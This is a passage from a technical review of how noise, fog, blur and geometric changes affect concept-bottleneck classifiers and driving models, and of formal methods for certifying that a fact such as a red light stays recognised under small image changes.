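| Noise, strength 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 1.28 |
| Noise, strength 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 3.26 |
| Noise, strength 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 4.84 |
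| 1 concept flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 | 1.87 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 | 3.61 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 | 4.46 |

The bottleneck model changed its answer more often at all nine strengths tested, but the gap was never more than 4.4 percentage points. After correction for nine comparisons, only the gap at five flipped concepts is statistically significant. The test slightly overstates even that gap's significance, because it treats the five subsets as independent when they came from one pool and could share pictures.

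Zhang and colleagues describe the concept vector as comparatively stable, even with ten concepts flipped. A small movement can still change the answer if the vector starts close to the boundary between two answers, as in the braking example. With 200 similar species, many boundaries lie close together, and a large weight on one concept magnifies the effect of a small movement.

But the paper doesn't report how far apart the vectors of two different birds usually are, so readers can't judge whether a movement of 4.46 is small. If unrelated birds were 5 apart, it would be almost a complete change. The movement and the share of changed answers also both grow as the images are changed more strongly. The results therefore fit a simpler account, in which the concepts move and the answers change with them.

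A changed answer may be correct, because flipping a concept is a fact-changing edit and a bird with different wings may belong to another species. The noise also flipped concepts, on average 0.4 of the generator's 15 per picture at its weakest and 4.1 at its strongest. The table can therefore show which classifier changes its answers less often on the same pictures, but not how often either is wrong.

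On RIVAL-10, whose classes include trucks and frogs, neither model changed any answers under noise of strength 0.5 or less. With ten flipped concepts, both changed about 6%. The researchers then added five classes that resemble the original ten to make the task harder. With five flipped concepts, the standard classifier changed 13.8% of its answers and the bottleneck model changed 10.5%. They conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. But the bottleneck model did slightly worse than the standard classifier on bird species, which are also similar. It had 15 concepts to separate 200 species, compared with 18 for the 15 classes here, which may explain part of the difference.

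Neither model was consistently more robust with a larger vocabulary. With ten flips and 27 concepts, the bottleneck model changed 9.3% of its answers and the standard classifier changed 9.4%. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.1% and 2.7%. In a deliberate search for harmful changes to the bird pictures, the bottleneck model was more robust to changes in the random numbers but less robust to changes in the concepts.

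### How much of a concept list survives noise and blur

The bird study counts changed answers, but a person who reads the facts also needs to know whether the list of active concepts stays the same. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) measured this in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* using the Jaccard overlap between the concepts active in a clean image and those active in its corrupted copy.

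Uyterlinde and colleagues replace CLIP's similarity scores with a curved space that contains both images and phrases, where each concept has a cone around it. A general concept such as "animal" has a wide cone, and a specific one such as "dog" has a narrower cone that should lie inside it. A concept is active if the image's vector falls within its cone, and the concept's value depends on how far inside the vector lies. If the vector shifts slightly, it may leave the "dog" cone but stay well inside the "animal" cone.

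A test of the new model used CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and weather, to small photographs from 100 classes, each at five strengths. The model chooses from 613 concepts. At the weakest strength, the overlap for a standard CLIP-style bottleneck fell as low as 0.3 under noise. The new model's overlap was about 0.3 higher on average across the corruptions, and it classified more images correctly under 13 of the 15. At the greatest strength, its average overlap exceeded 0.7.

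If the two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.7 means that 82% of the concepts active in the clean image remain active, and an overlap of 0.3 means that 46% do.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the baseline, which normally has no list of active concepts because it scores every concept and its head uses all the scores. The researchers applied a threshold to get a list of similar length. A concept whose score falls from just above the threshold to just below it drops off the list, even though the change would barely affect the output of the baseline's usual head. A low overlap between lists therefore doesn't imply an unstable decision.

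Overlap can also be high because some concepts are general enough to be active in almost any photograph. If each photograph activates 100 concepts, and 60 of them are active in every photograph, even two unrelated photographs have an overlap of at least 60/140, or 0.43. Uyterlinde and colleagues reduced this effect by removing roughly the most general fifth of the concepts before testing, but they do not report the overlap between unrelated photographs, which would show how much of the effect remains. They also acknowledge that their experiments only partly separate the effect of the curved space from the effect of how they compute activations.

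### Why correcting a fact can fail to help

In an earlier example, glare hid a red lamp, and the car braked after a person changed red(light) to true. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that such corrections can fail on noisy or otherwise shifted images if the model also passes unnamed information to its head.

Designers add this extra route because a short list of concepts may not contain everything needed for the decision. Suppose a network represents a traffic light with two numbers. The first is 1 if the light is red. The second carries other information from the image. In training, it ranged from 0 for near lights to 1 for distant ones. The head brakes if the first number minus the second is above 0.5.

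In fog, the network misses a red light 20 m away, and the second number jumps to 3, a value that never occurred in training. A person corrects the first number to 1, but the result is 1 − 3 = −2, so the car still drives on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this failure leakage poisoning.

One widely used design, the concept embedding model, gives every concept a whole vector instead of a single number. The vector is a mixture,

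*ĉ* = *p* *c*⁺(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻(*x*)

where *p* is the predicted probability of the concept, *c*⁺(*x*) is a vector for "present" and *c*⁻(*x*) one for "absent". Correcting the concept to "present" sets *p* to 1 and leaves *c*⁺(*x*). But the network has computed *c*⁺(*x*) from the same noisy image *x*, so the noise still reaches the head.

In a simple bottleneck, a correction replaces the value with exactly 0 or 1. Once a person has corrected every concept, the head receives the same input whether the image was clear or noisy, and the researchers found that accuracy on clear and noisy images became equal. The concept embedding model remained clearly less accurate on noisy images even after every correction. This makes failures harder to diagnose, because a decision that is still wrong when all the facts are right may be due to the head, the choice of concepts or the extra route.

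Their proposed model, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

*c*⁺(*x*) = *c̄*⁺ + (1 − *H*(*p*)) *r*⁺(*x*)

Here *c̄*⁺ is the same for every image, *r*⁺(*x*) is the extra part that varies with the image, and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the prediction, which is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.95, 71% of the extra part remains. At *p* = 0.7, 12% remains, and at *p* = 0.5 none does. The idea is that shifted images tend to make the concept predictions less certain, so the model relies more on the fixed vectors when the extra information is least reliable. During training, the program also drops some of the extra parts at random so the head learns to work without them.

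The researchers tested this on birds, other animals, faces and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed the images mainly by adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or very dark. On a bird task with only a quarter of the usual concepts, MixCEM and the concept embedding model were nearly equally accurate on clean images (74.5% and 74.4%). With 5% of pixels corrupted and no corrections, accuracy fell to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the concept embedding model, so MixCEM prevented only a small part of the initial loss.

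Its advantage grew with more human corrections, which the researchers simulated by supplying the true labels. On a task with 50 kinds of animal and a tenth of the usual concepts, they report that it improved on the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on noisy images. They saw similar benefits with blur, lower resolution and geometric distortion.

They also trained models on bird images whose backgrounds revealed the species, then tested them on images without this link. With a reduced list of concepts, MixCEM again did better than the other designs that have an extra route. With the full list and no corrections, a design built on fixed vectors did better than MixCEM.

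The method depends on the network becoming uncertain when its input is unusual. If glare makes the car's network 95% sure that a red light isn't red, 71% of the extra part still reaches the head. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out another limit, that people can't correct a concept if the noise has made it unrecognisable to them too.

### When a driving model changes its explanation

Alpamayo R1 is an open-weight driving model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters. It takes in several camera views, writes a short explanation (for example, that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking), and plans a path of 64 points for the next 6.4 seconds. In *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA employees Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran their company's model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes.

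They altered each scene in eight ways: four strengths of random pixel noise, two of fog, a darker image and a brighter one. This gave 15,968 pairs, each with a clear scene and an altered one. For each pair, they compared the explanations and the planned paths. An explanation counted as changed if even one word differed.

The explanation changed in 34% of pairs. The distance between the two paths averaged 21.8 m in those pairs and 4.1 m in the rest. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points, so if the gap is the same at every point, the distance is eight times that gap. A distance of 21.8 m then corresponds to a gap of 2.7 m at each point, and 4.1 m to a gap of 0.5 m.

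Priyadershi and Frtunikj count a distance above 5 m as unsafe. By their definition, 5 m corresponds to a constant gap of about 0.6 m along the path, or to a gap that grows steadily to about 1.1 m at the end. Either gap could matter beside a parked car, but neither would take a car across several lanes, contrary to their claim that 5 m is enough to do so at motorway speed.

The paper's error rates can be used to calculate how often the explanation and the path changed together or separately. In this table, a path counts as changed if the distance is above 5 m. The last column shows how much the average gap between the planned path and the car's actual path rose from 2.00 m, its value on clear images.

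| Alteration | Both changed (%) | Only explanation changed (%) | Only path changed (%) | Neither changed (%) | Added error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, weakest | 15 | 3 | 4 | 78 | 0.01 |
| Light fog | 14 | 3 | 4 | 79 | 0.06 |
| Brighter | 25 | 7 | 9 | 59 | 0.06 |
| Heavy fog | 28 | 5 | 19 | 47 | 0.09 |
| Noise, second level | 29 | 6 | 19 | 46 | 0.07 |
| Darker | 33 | 6 | 19 | 42 | 0.05 |
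| Noise, third level | 38 | 7 | 23 | 32 | 0.15 |
| Noise, strongest | 45 | 8 | 26 | 21 | 0.30 |

A changed explanation was a good sign of a changed path. Across all alterations, 83% of changed explanations came with a changed path. But 35% of changed paths came with exactly the same explanation as before, so an inspector reading only the explanations would have missed them. Under the strongest noise, the path changed while the explanation stayed the same in about a quarter of all scenes.

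A car can often take more than one safe path through a scene, and the last column shows that a changed path is often no worse than the original. The strongest noise altered 71% of the paths but raised the average error by only 0.30 m. The darker image altered about half of them and raised the error by 0.05 m.

It is also unclear how many of the changed explanations contain changed facts. *Lost in Fog* reports that 98.9% of them involve a different action word or a different reference to an object, and that pure rewording is negligible. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that 71% of changed explanations kept the same type of action, and it calls many of these surface rewrites. Both figures can be right if the new text often names a different object but recommends the same action, but the papers still disagree about how common rewording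 is. The follow-up also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how much of the text changed and how far the path moved.

Some of the changes may occur because the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities. The researchers reset the random numbers before every run, so the same image always gives the same text. But if fog shifts a probability slightly, the same random number can select a different word, and the rest of the sentence may differ too. Running the clear images twice with different random numbers would show how often the explanation and path change when the image doesn't.

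The link also does not show that the explanation controls the path, since both could depend on the same disturbed activations. In a separate test, the researchers cut the explanation to a single token, and the average error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. This suggests that writing the explanation helps the model plan, but the researchers acknowledge that shortening it also changes how much text the model generates before planning.

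### Scenes with a stop signal

The 302 scenes in which the car has to respond to a stop signal are the closest to the running example. They had the steepest rise in error, up to 0.36 m, of any scene type with at least 100 examples.

The follow-up nevertheless rates them as tolerant of noise. It defines the safe limit for each type of scene as the strongest noise at which the average error stays within 15% of its value on clear images. Stop-signal scenes pass at the strongest noise tested, while lane-keeping scenes pass only up to the third noise level.

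Part of this difference arises because the limit is a percentage of the error on clear images. In stop-signal scenes that error was 2.47 m, so 15% allows a rise of 0.37 m, slightly more than the observed 0.36 m. In lane-keeping scenes it was 1.31 m, which allows a rise of only 0.20 m. The stop-signal result also depends on which scenes are sampled. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeated the calculation on random resamples, stop-signal scenes passed at the strongest noise only 56% of the time.

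When noise does change the model's response to a stop signal, large shifts in the car's path are more common than in lane keeping. The pairs with changed explanations were sorted into six bands by the distance between the paths. The two highest bands, which average 76 m and 124 m, contained 11.8% of the stop-signal pairs and 2.9% of the lane-keeping pairs. A car that stops is soon far from one that drives on, while a small error in following a lane shifts the path only a little.

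These results cover the model's paths and the wording of its explanations. The researchers did not check whether the explanations named the right colour of light, so the accuracy of red(light) under noise and fog is unknown for this model. They also applied the noise to each frame separately and did not test how the model reacts to the consequences of its own driving.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

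Suppose a model is asked for the colour of 100 red lights. It answers "red" for 90 of them in clear images, 88 in fog and 86 when the image is blank. The blank images show that the model can give almost all of these answers without a light in the image, so the small drop in fog doesn't show that the model is robust. This could happen if the question mentions that the car is waiting, or if most lights in the training questions were red.

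DriveBench, a benchmark that Xie, Kong and colleagues published in 2025, tests 12 vision-language models for this kind of failure in driving, under 17 input conditions. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj's summary, models given degraded images relied more on what the text suggested than on what the images showed. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in its answers about maps hardly fell when it answered without the maps.

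Something similar may happen in Alpamayo R1. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that, under severe noise, its language part produces likely phrases while its path still depends on the damaged image. This would explain why many paths changed while the explanation stayed the same. They also observed that the model's statements that the road ahead is clear were just as firm when the image was corrupted. But they did not run the model on blank images, which would test the idea directly. An experiment by Manalu and colleagues suggests that such explanations do depend on the image when it is clear, since explanations from the driving models they tested no longer mentioned objects that had been erased from it.

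### How far the results agree

The three patterns have unequal support. The best evidence that decisions can change while facts stay stable comes from leakage poisoning, where noise lowered accuracy even when researchers set every fact to its true value. The driving results also support this pattern, since the path changed while the explanation stayed the same in 4% to 26% of scenes. They are weaker evidence because a short explanation leaves out most of what the model perceives. The bird study adds little because its concept vectors also changed.

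Stable decisions with unstable facts were less common in the driving tests. The explanation changed while the decision stayed the same in 3% to 8% of scenes, and some of those changes were probably rewording. The CIFAR-100 tests may include more cases that the overlap scores don't show, but finding them would require the researchers to report, for each image, whether the answer changed along with the concepts. DriveBench provides the most direct evidence from driving of answers that do not depend on the image, while the fallback in Alpamayo R1 is still a hypothesis.

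These rates can't be compared directly across tasks. The weakest noise changed 27% of a ResNet-50's answers on birds, where there are 200 similar answers to choose from, and none on RIVAL-10, where there are ten distinct ones. Explanations can differ in even more ways, so Alpamayo R1's 18% rate under its weakest noise doesn't show whether it is more or less stable than a ResNet-50 on either task.

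Much of this evidence also comes from small images or older models. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, CIFAR-100 photographs are 32 pixels wide, and the original DriveBench study tested models that predate its first appearance in January 2025. Alpamayo R1 is more recent but has a successor. None of these studies tests the largest general-purpose models of 2026, which may have quite different flip rates. Increasing model size alone is less likely to eliminate leakage poisoning, because it arises whenever unnamed information from a damaged image can still reach the head after a correction.

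## Proving that a fact holds for every small change to an image

A test tries only some of the possible altered images, whereas a proof of certified robustness covers every image in a stated set. Let *s*(*x*) be the score for red(light) on an image *x*, and suppose that it is above the threshold *τ*. The usual claim to prove is

*s*(*x*′) > *τ* for every *x*′ whose numbers each differ from those of *x* by at most ε

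If the claim is true, no noise or deliberate attack within that limit can make red(light) false. For a predicate that is false of *x*, the proof must instead show that the score stays below the threshold.

The images *x*′ fill a box with one dimension for each number in the image. A colour image of 320 × 240 pixels contains 230,400 numbers, so even the corners of its box are too many to test.

### Interval bound propagation

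The simplest way to prove such a claim is to calculate with intervals instead of single numbers throughout the network. Gowal and colleagues (2018) used this method, called interval bound propagation, to train robust networks. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the program takes the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. For the highest possible value, it does the reverse. It then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to both ends of the resulting interval.

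Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4. The network computes two hidden values from them and combines these into a score. The fact red(light) is true if the score is above zero. The unaltered image has a score of 0.3.

| Quantity | Interval for ε = 0.05 | Interval for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| *b* | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| *h*₁ = ReLU(2*a* − *b*) | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
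| *h*₂ = ReLU(*a* − *b*) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| *s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.55 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

With ε = 0.05, the lower bound on the score is 0.05, which proves that red(light) is true for every image in the box. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound is −0.2 and the proof fails, although the claim is still true. In this box *b* never exceeds *a*, so ReLU changes nothing and the score is (2*a* − *b*) − (*a* − *b*) − 0.3 = *a* − 0.3, which has a true minimum of 0.2.

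The bound of −0.2 combines two values that cannot occur together. *h*₁ falls to 0.5 only when *a* and *b* are both 0.5, while *h*₂ rises to 0.4 only when *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3. When the program stores *h*₁ and *h*₂ as separate intervals, it loses the information that both depend on the same two pixels.

This loss can only make the intervals too wide. At every step, the interval contains every value the network can compute for an image in the box, so the last interval contains every possible score. If its lower end is above zero, every image in the box scores above zero. The method can therefore fail to prove a true claim, but apart from rounding errors it never proves a false one. It is fast because bounding a network takes roughly as much work as running it twice.

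### From a network's outputs to a driving rule

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) extended such proofs from a network's outputs to logical rules over those outputs in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, published as *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*. These rules hold with some probability, unlike NESAL and Con_spec rules, which are either true or false.

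In their driving example, two networks receive the same dashcam image. One outputs the probability of a red light and the probability of a car in front. The other chooses between braking and accelerating. It ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The rules are

red light ∨ car in front → brake
accelerate ↔ ¬brake

where ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "if and only if".

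Five combinations of facts and actions satisfy both rules. The car may brake with any of the four combinations of red light and car in front, or it may accelerate if there is neither. The four braking combinations together have the probability of braking, so the probability that the rules hold is

*P* = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car)

A program compiles the rules into this formula once and attaches it to the two networks as a final layer. Because the formula contains only addition, subtraction and multiplication, existing tools can bound the whole system from the pixels to *P*. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if *P* stays above 0.5 throughout the box.

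Suppose the bounds on the networks' outputs are 0.3 to 0.4 for red, 0.1 to 0.2 for car and 0.6 to 0.9 for brake. Since accelerate is always 1 − brake, *P* rises with brake and falls with red and car. The exact range is therefore

- lowest: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.792
- highest: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.963

Interval arithmetic treats accelerate as a separate quantity between 0.1 and 0.4, which gives

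- lowest: 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648
- highest: 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.152

No probability can be 1.152, but the proof depends only on the lower bound, and 0.648 is still above 0.5. If brake ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, the proof would fail because interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of 0.348, even though the exact minimum would be 0.636.

Calculating the lowest and highest values of such a formula exactly can be slow. These values always occur with each input at either the low or the high end of its interval, but *n* inputs have 2ⁿ such combinations, and in the worst case a program has to check them all.

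To measure how much precision the faster method loses, Manginas and colleagues compared two ways of bounding formulas for the sum of several handwritten digits. One used intervals and the other computed exact bounds with an optimisation program. Both versions bounded the digit-reading network with intervals. With ε = 0.001, both certified 90.6% of the two-digit sums. For five digits, the interval version certified 76.7% and the exact version 78.3%. With ε = 0.01 and five digits, the exact version finished no sums in 72 hours, even though it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the interval version used one. Marabou, the solver behind NESAL, took 314 seconds per image to check the digit-reading network alone.

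### The test on dashcam images

Manginas and colleagues then tested the driving rules on ROAD-R, a set of 22 dashcam videos with labelled objects and actions. They took one frame every two seconds and kept only frames whose labels satisfy the rules. In these frames, the car is stopped if there is a red light or a stopped car ahead, and moving forward otherwise. This left 3,143 frames of 320 × 240 pixels. They trained two six-layer networks, an object detector and an action selector, on 80% of the frames and used the rest, about 630, for the test. On these, the object detector was 97.2% accurate and the action selector 96.3%.

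| ε | As a share of one grey level (%) | Frames certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.3 | 96.82 |
| 0.00005 | 1.3 | 92.68 |
| 0.0001 | 2.6 | 82.64 |
| 0.0005 | 13 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 26 | 0 |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds at every ε, which is fast for a proof about an image of this size.

However, the changes it covers are extremely small. The paper does not state the scale of its pixel values, so the middle column assumes the common scale from 0 to 1. An image with 8 bits per colour has 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. Even the largest ε is only a quarter of that, so the original is the only 8-bit image in its box. Shrinking a photograph can produce values between two levels, but even then a second photograph of the same junction, taken a moment later, would almost certainly lie outside the box.

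The last row does not show that an attack exists for every frame at ε = 0.001, because the computed intervals can be much wider than the real changes in the network's output. Suppose each of the six layers makes the intervals five times wider. For ε = 0.00001, an interval that is 0.00002 wide at the pixels is then about 0.3 wide at the output. For ε = 0.001, the output interval is about 31 wide, which allows almost any probability, even if the real output hardly moves. Showing that the network is fragile requires finding an image in the box that breaks the rules, and Manginas and colleagues report no such search. They propose using tighter bounds and expect that training networks specifically for certification would substantially increase the largest ε at which their proofs succeed.

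Certifying a frame also doesn't guarantee that red(light) is right, or even that it keeps its value. If brake stays above 0.9, so does *P*, whatever happens to red, so the proof succeeds even if some image in the box flips the fact. It is more dangerous if both networks miss a red light and output 0.05 for each of red, car and brake. *P* is then 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.91, so the rules appear to hold while the car accelerates through the light.

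An engineer can certify the fact itself by bounding only the detector's output for red and checking that it stays above the threshold. This check doesn't involve the rules or the action network.

### Haze, contrast and blur

Fog changes pixels by far more than 0.001, but enlarging the box to cover such changes can also include images for which the fact should be different. A lamp with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 looks red, while one with 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 looks green. A box with ε = 0.5 around the red lamp includes the green one, for which red(light) should be false. The claim that red(light) never changes within this box is therefore false for any network that can tell red from green.

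Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, instead describe each effect with a formula that has one strength, here called *k*, between 0 and 1. For haze of colour *C*, each pixel *x* becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + *kC*

At *k* = 0 the image is clear, and at *k* = 1 it is uniformly the colour of the haze. With white haze at *k* = 0.3, a dark pixel value of 0.2 becomes 0.44. The proof must cover every image on the straight line from the photograph to the uniform image, up to a chosen *k*. This line has one dimension, while a box around a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072.

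In the two-number network from the interval example, white haze up to *k* = 0.4 raises *a* from 0.6 to at most 0.76 and *b* from 0.4 to at most 0.64. If the program treats *a* and *b* as unrelated intervals, the lower bound on the score is −0.1 and the proof fails. But along the line of hazy images, 2*a* − *b* is 0.8 + 0.2*k*, which lies between 0.8 and 0.88, and *a* − *b* is 0.2(1 − *k*), which lies between 0.12 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3. This proof covers changes in *b* of up to 0.24, whereas the interval proof failed on a box that allowed changes of only 0.1.

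Paterson and colleagues extended Marabou to accept the haze formula. Marabou needs constraints that are linear or made of linear pieces, and the formulas for contrast and blur don't have this form in *k*. For contrast, each pixel becomes (*x* − 0.5*k*)/(1 − *k*), cut off at 0 and 1, so bright areas get brighter and dark areas get darker. For blur, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights spread out as *k* grows. The researchers tested networks under contrast and blur but didn't prove anything about how the networks behave under either change.

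The haze proofs used small networks, 30 images of German speed-limit signs and 30 photographs from CIFAR-10. For every sign, the proof gave the same haze limit as an ordinary search. A certificate for arbitrary small pixel changes is a poor guide to which network will withstand more haze. For one sign, network 1B withstood pixel changes three times as large as network 1A did (0.006 compared with 0.002), but 1A withstood more haze (0.623 compared with 0.525).

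On one photograph of a truck, the proof found an error that the search had missed. The network classified the truck correctly in the clear image, misclassified it as a car at strength *k* = 0.0723, was correct again at 0.18, and was wrong again at 0.365. The search starts at 0.5 and repeatedly halves the interval between a strength where the network is correct and one where it is wrong. The network was correct at 0.25, so the search never tested anything weaker. An engineer could make the same mistake by testing red(light) in moderate fog and assuming that thin fog must be easier.

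The proof covers exactly the images that the formula produces. The formula adds the same amount of haze at every distance, which Paterson and colleagues describe as a simplifying assumption, so the proof does not cover haze that varies with distance. It also does not cover hazy images with even slight sensor noise, because the noise changes pixels in ways the formula does not.

Two of the larger networks classified an image of uniform haze as one particular speed-limit sign. That class appeared almost immune to haze in the tests because the networks still output it when haze hid the sign completely.

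### Objects that move and cameras that tilt

A small movement of the image can change a pixel's value a lot. Suppose a row of pixels crosses the edge of a bright lamp and has the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. If the image shifts right by a fraction *d* of a pixel, and a program computes the new values by linear interpolation, the third value becomes 0.9 − 0.8*d*, so a shift of half a pixel lowers it by 0.4. But the value is a known function of *d*, so a proof can use *d* as its only unknown, as it does with the strength of haze.

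When an image rotates, each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. DeepG, a method by Balunović and colleagues (2019), finds two straight lines and guarantees that the curve stays between them. The network's bounds can then start from these lines instead of from a box.

DeepG applies one movement to the whole image, which suits a tilted camera but not a scene whose objects move separately, such as a lorry driving past a traffic light. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) give each object its own outline and its own movement. For a robot arm with two links, for example, the first joint may be at any angle from 45° to 50° and the second from 10° to 13°. The program bounds the pixels of each link separately, then bounds the image formed by laying the links over the background. It passes these bounds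 through the network that controls the arm and through the equations of motion to find where the arm could be one step later.

The tests used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum, and swinging a two-link arm. For images of 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the possible views took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for the arm. The bounds on the system's position grew looser with every step into the future.

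At the junction, such a proof could cover every view in which the traffic light and the cars lie within stated ranges of position and angle. It would require an exact outline of each object, a known background, and a formula that links the scene to the pixels. Estornell and colleagues consider the method well suited to simulators, where this information is available, and say that real scenes would need further guarantees. For example, shadows and reflections also change when a lorry moves, and each would need its own formula.

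If the light also shrinks in the image, a proof about its distance has to compare the network's estimate with a target that changes too.

### A tolerance for estimated distances

*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) allows a tolerance Δ around the labelled value when a network estimates a quantity such as the distance to the light. The tolerance may come from a contract between a car maker and its supplier, or from variation in the labels. Cheng found that when a person marks the centre of a lane twice in an image 1,280 pixels wide, the two marks commonly differ by 10 pixels.

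The proof starts at a late layer of the network. It lets every activation there change by up to κ and uses interval bound propagation to compute lower and upper bounds on the output. During training, the program penalises bounds that fall outside the tolerance Δ around the label. Suppose the label is 34 m and Δ is 2 m, so outputs from 32 to 36 m are acceptable. If the bounds are 33 m and 37.5 m, the lower bound has an error of 0 m and the upper bound has an error of 1.5 m. The program averages these to get 0.75 m, squares the result and adds it to the training loss.

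If training reduces this loss to zero, then for any image whose activations at that layer all lie within κ of those of a training image, the network's output is guaranteed to lie within Δ of that training image's label. With Δ = 2 m, the predicate distance(light) < 40 m is true for all images this close to a training image labelled below 38 m.

The guarantee covers any image whose activations are close enough to those of the training images, however much the pixels change. This can include images with fog, a new camera angle or a different car in view. Nobody can list all these images in advance, so a program has to compare each new image's activations with those of the training images.

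The guarantee also assumes that images with similar activations show lights at similar distances. If the earlier layers give a light at 60 m almost the same activations as one at 34 m, the proof guarantees an output between 32 and 36 m for both, which is wrong for the light at 60 m. Starting the proof at a late layer makes the calculation easier because it skips the earlier layers, but this confusion could arise in those layers.

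In practice, Cheng notes, the loss does not get close to zero, so the guarantee does not hold for the whole training set. It still holds for each training image whose own loss is zero, but Cheng does not report how many there are. Cheng trained six networks to find the centre of the car's lane, trained them further with Δ = 10 pixels and κ = 0.01, and tested them with attacks. After the extra training, it took a stronger attack to move the output of some networks by 80 pixels on a large share of the images. For at least one network, the extra training made little difference. These results are evidence of better resistance to one simple kind of attack, but they do not prove resistance to every small change.

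### Images described by another network

No formula covers everything that can vary in a street scene, so researchers have trained image-generating networks to use instead. The solver varies a few numbers fed into the generator and tracks how the network under test processes the resulting images.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for networks that steer a car in the CARLA simulator. They use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder compresses each image from 5,120 grey pixels (80 × 64) to a code of 8 numbers and whose decoder turns codes back into images. They collect the codes of images that call for a certain range of steering and draw a region with flat sides around them. A solver then checks that the steering network's output stays within that range for every image the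 decoder can produce from the region.

The researchers checked five properties on two networks. Two require the car never to steer left on images where it should steer right, or the reverse. The other three require the steering to stay within narrower ranges. Both networks met all five on ordinary images. To cover other conditions, they trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or motion blur.

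| Condition | NvidiaNet: properties met | ResNet18: properties met |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±20% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness ±40% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness ±50% | not reported | 3 of 5 |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | not reported | 5 of 5 |

Nearly every successful proof took less than a second. When the researchers worked with pixel boxes directly, comparable proofs took 3 to 5 seconds.

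These proofs cover only images produced by the decoder. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing a photograph with its reconstruction changes the steering by very little, and aim for about 1%. They can measure this only on the images they have. The assumption would be riskier for a traffic light, because a lit lamp takes up few pixels and a code of 8 numbers for the whole scene could easily omit it. A solver might then certify the braking rule over a set of images in which no lamp is visible. The regions also leave out unusual images, because the researchers keep only codes within two standard deviations of the average.

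Their formal definition of the regions is also a problem, because it says an image "calls for" a steering range if the network under test chooses that range. A proof based on this definition shows that the network behaves consistently between similar images, but not that it steers the right way.

The generator in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* takes physical quantities as inputs instead of an autoencoder's unnamed code numbers. It draws the view from a car approaching a stationary obstacle, given the car's distance and speed and the sun's height, which ranges from 0° to 90°. The claim is that the car stops in time for every sun height in that range, even if it changes arbitrarily from one image to the next. This claim covers the whole drive rather than a single fact, but it depends on a network that estimates the distance from each image.

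The researchers divided the starting distances (0 to 60 m) and speeds (0 to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, they had proved that the car stops in time from 4,677 cells and found a collision in 3,498. They had not yet analysed most of the remaining 1,825. Many of the collisions are unavoidable. At full braking, the simulated car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 25 m to stop from 20 m/s. By the same calculation, no controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting points, which accounts for most of the 35% of cells with a collision.

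The generator's images are still rough copies. On simulator frames held back from training, they differed from the originals by a root mean square of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 grey levels. That is over 100 times the largest ε in the ROAD-R test. An earlier generator with about 130 times as many parameters did worse, at 0.191. A proof over the generator's images therefore does not strictly cover even the simulator's, and the paper acknowledges that no formal guarantee connects them to a real camera. Estornell and colleagues make the same objection to learned image generators in general, and prefer explicit formulas for this reason.

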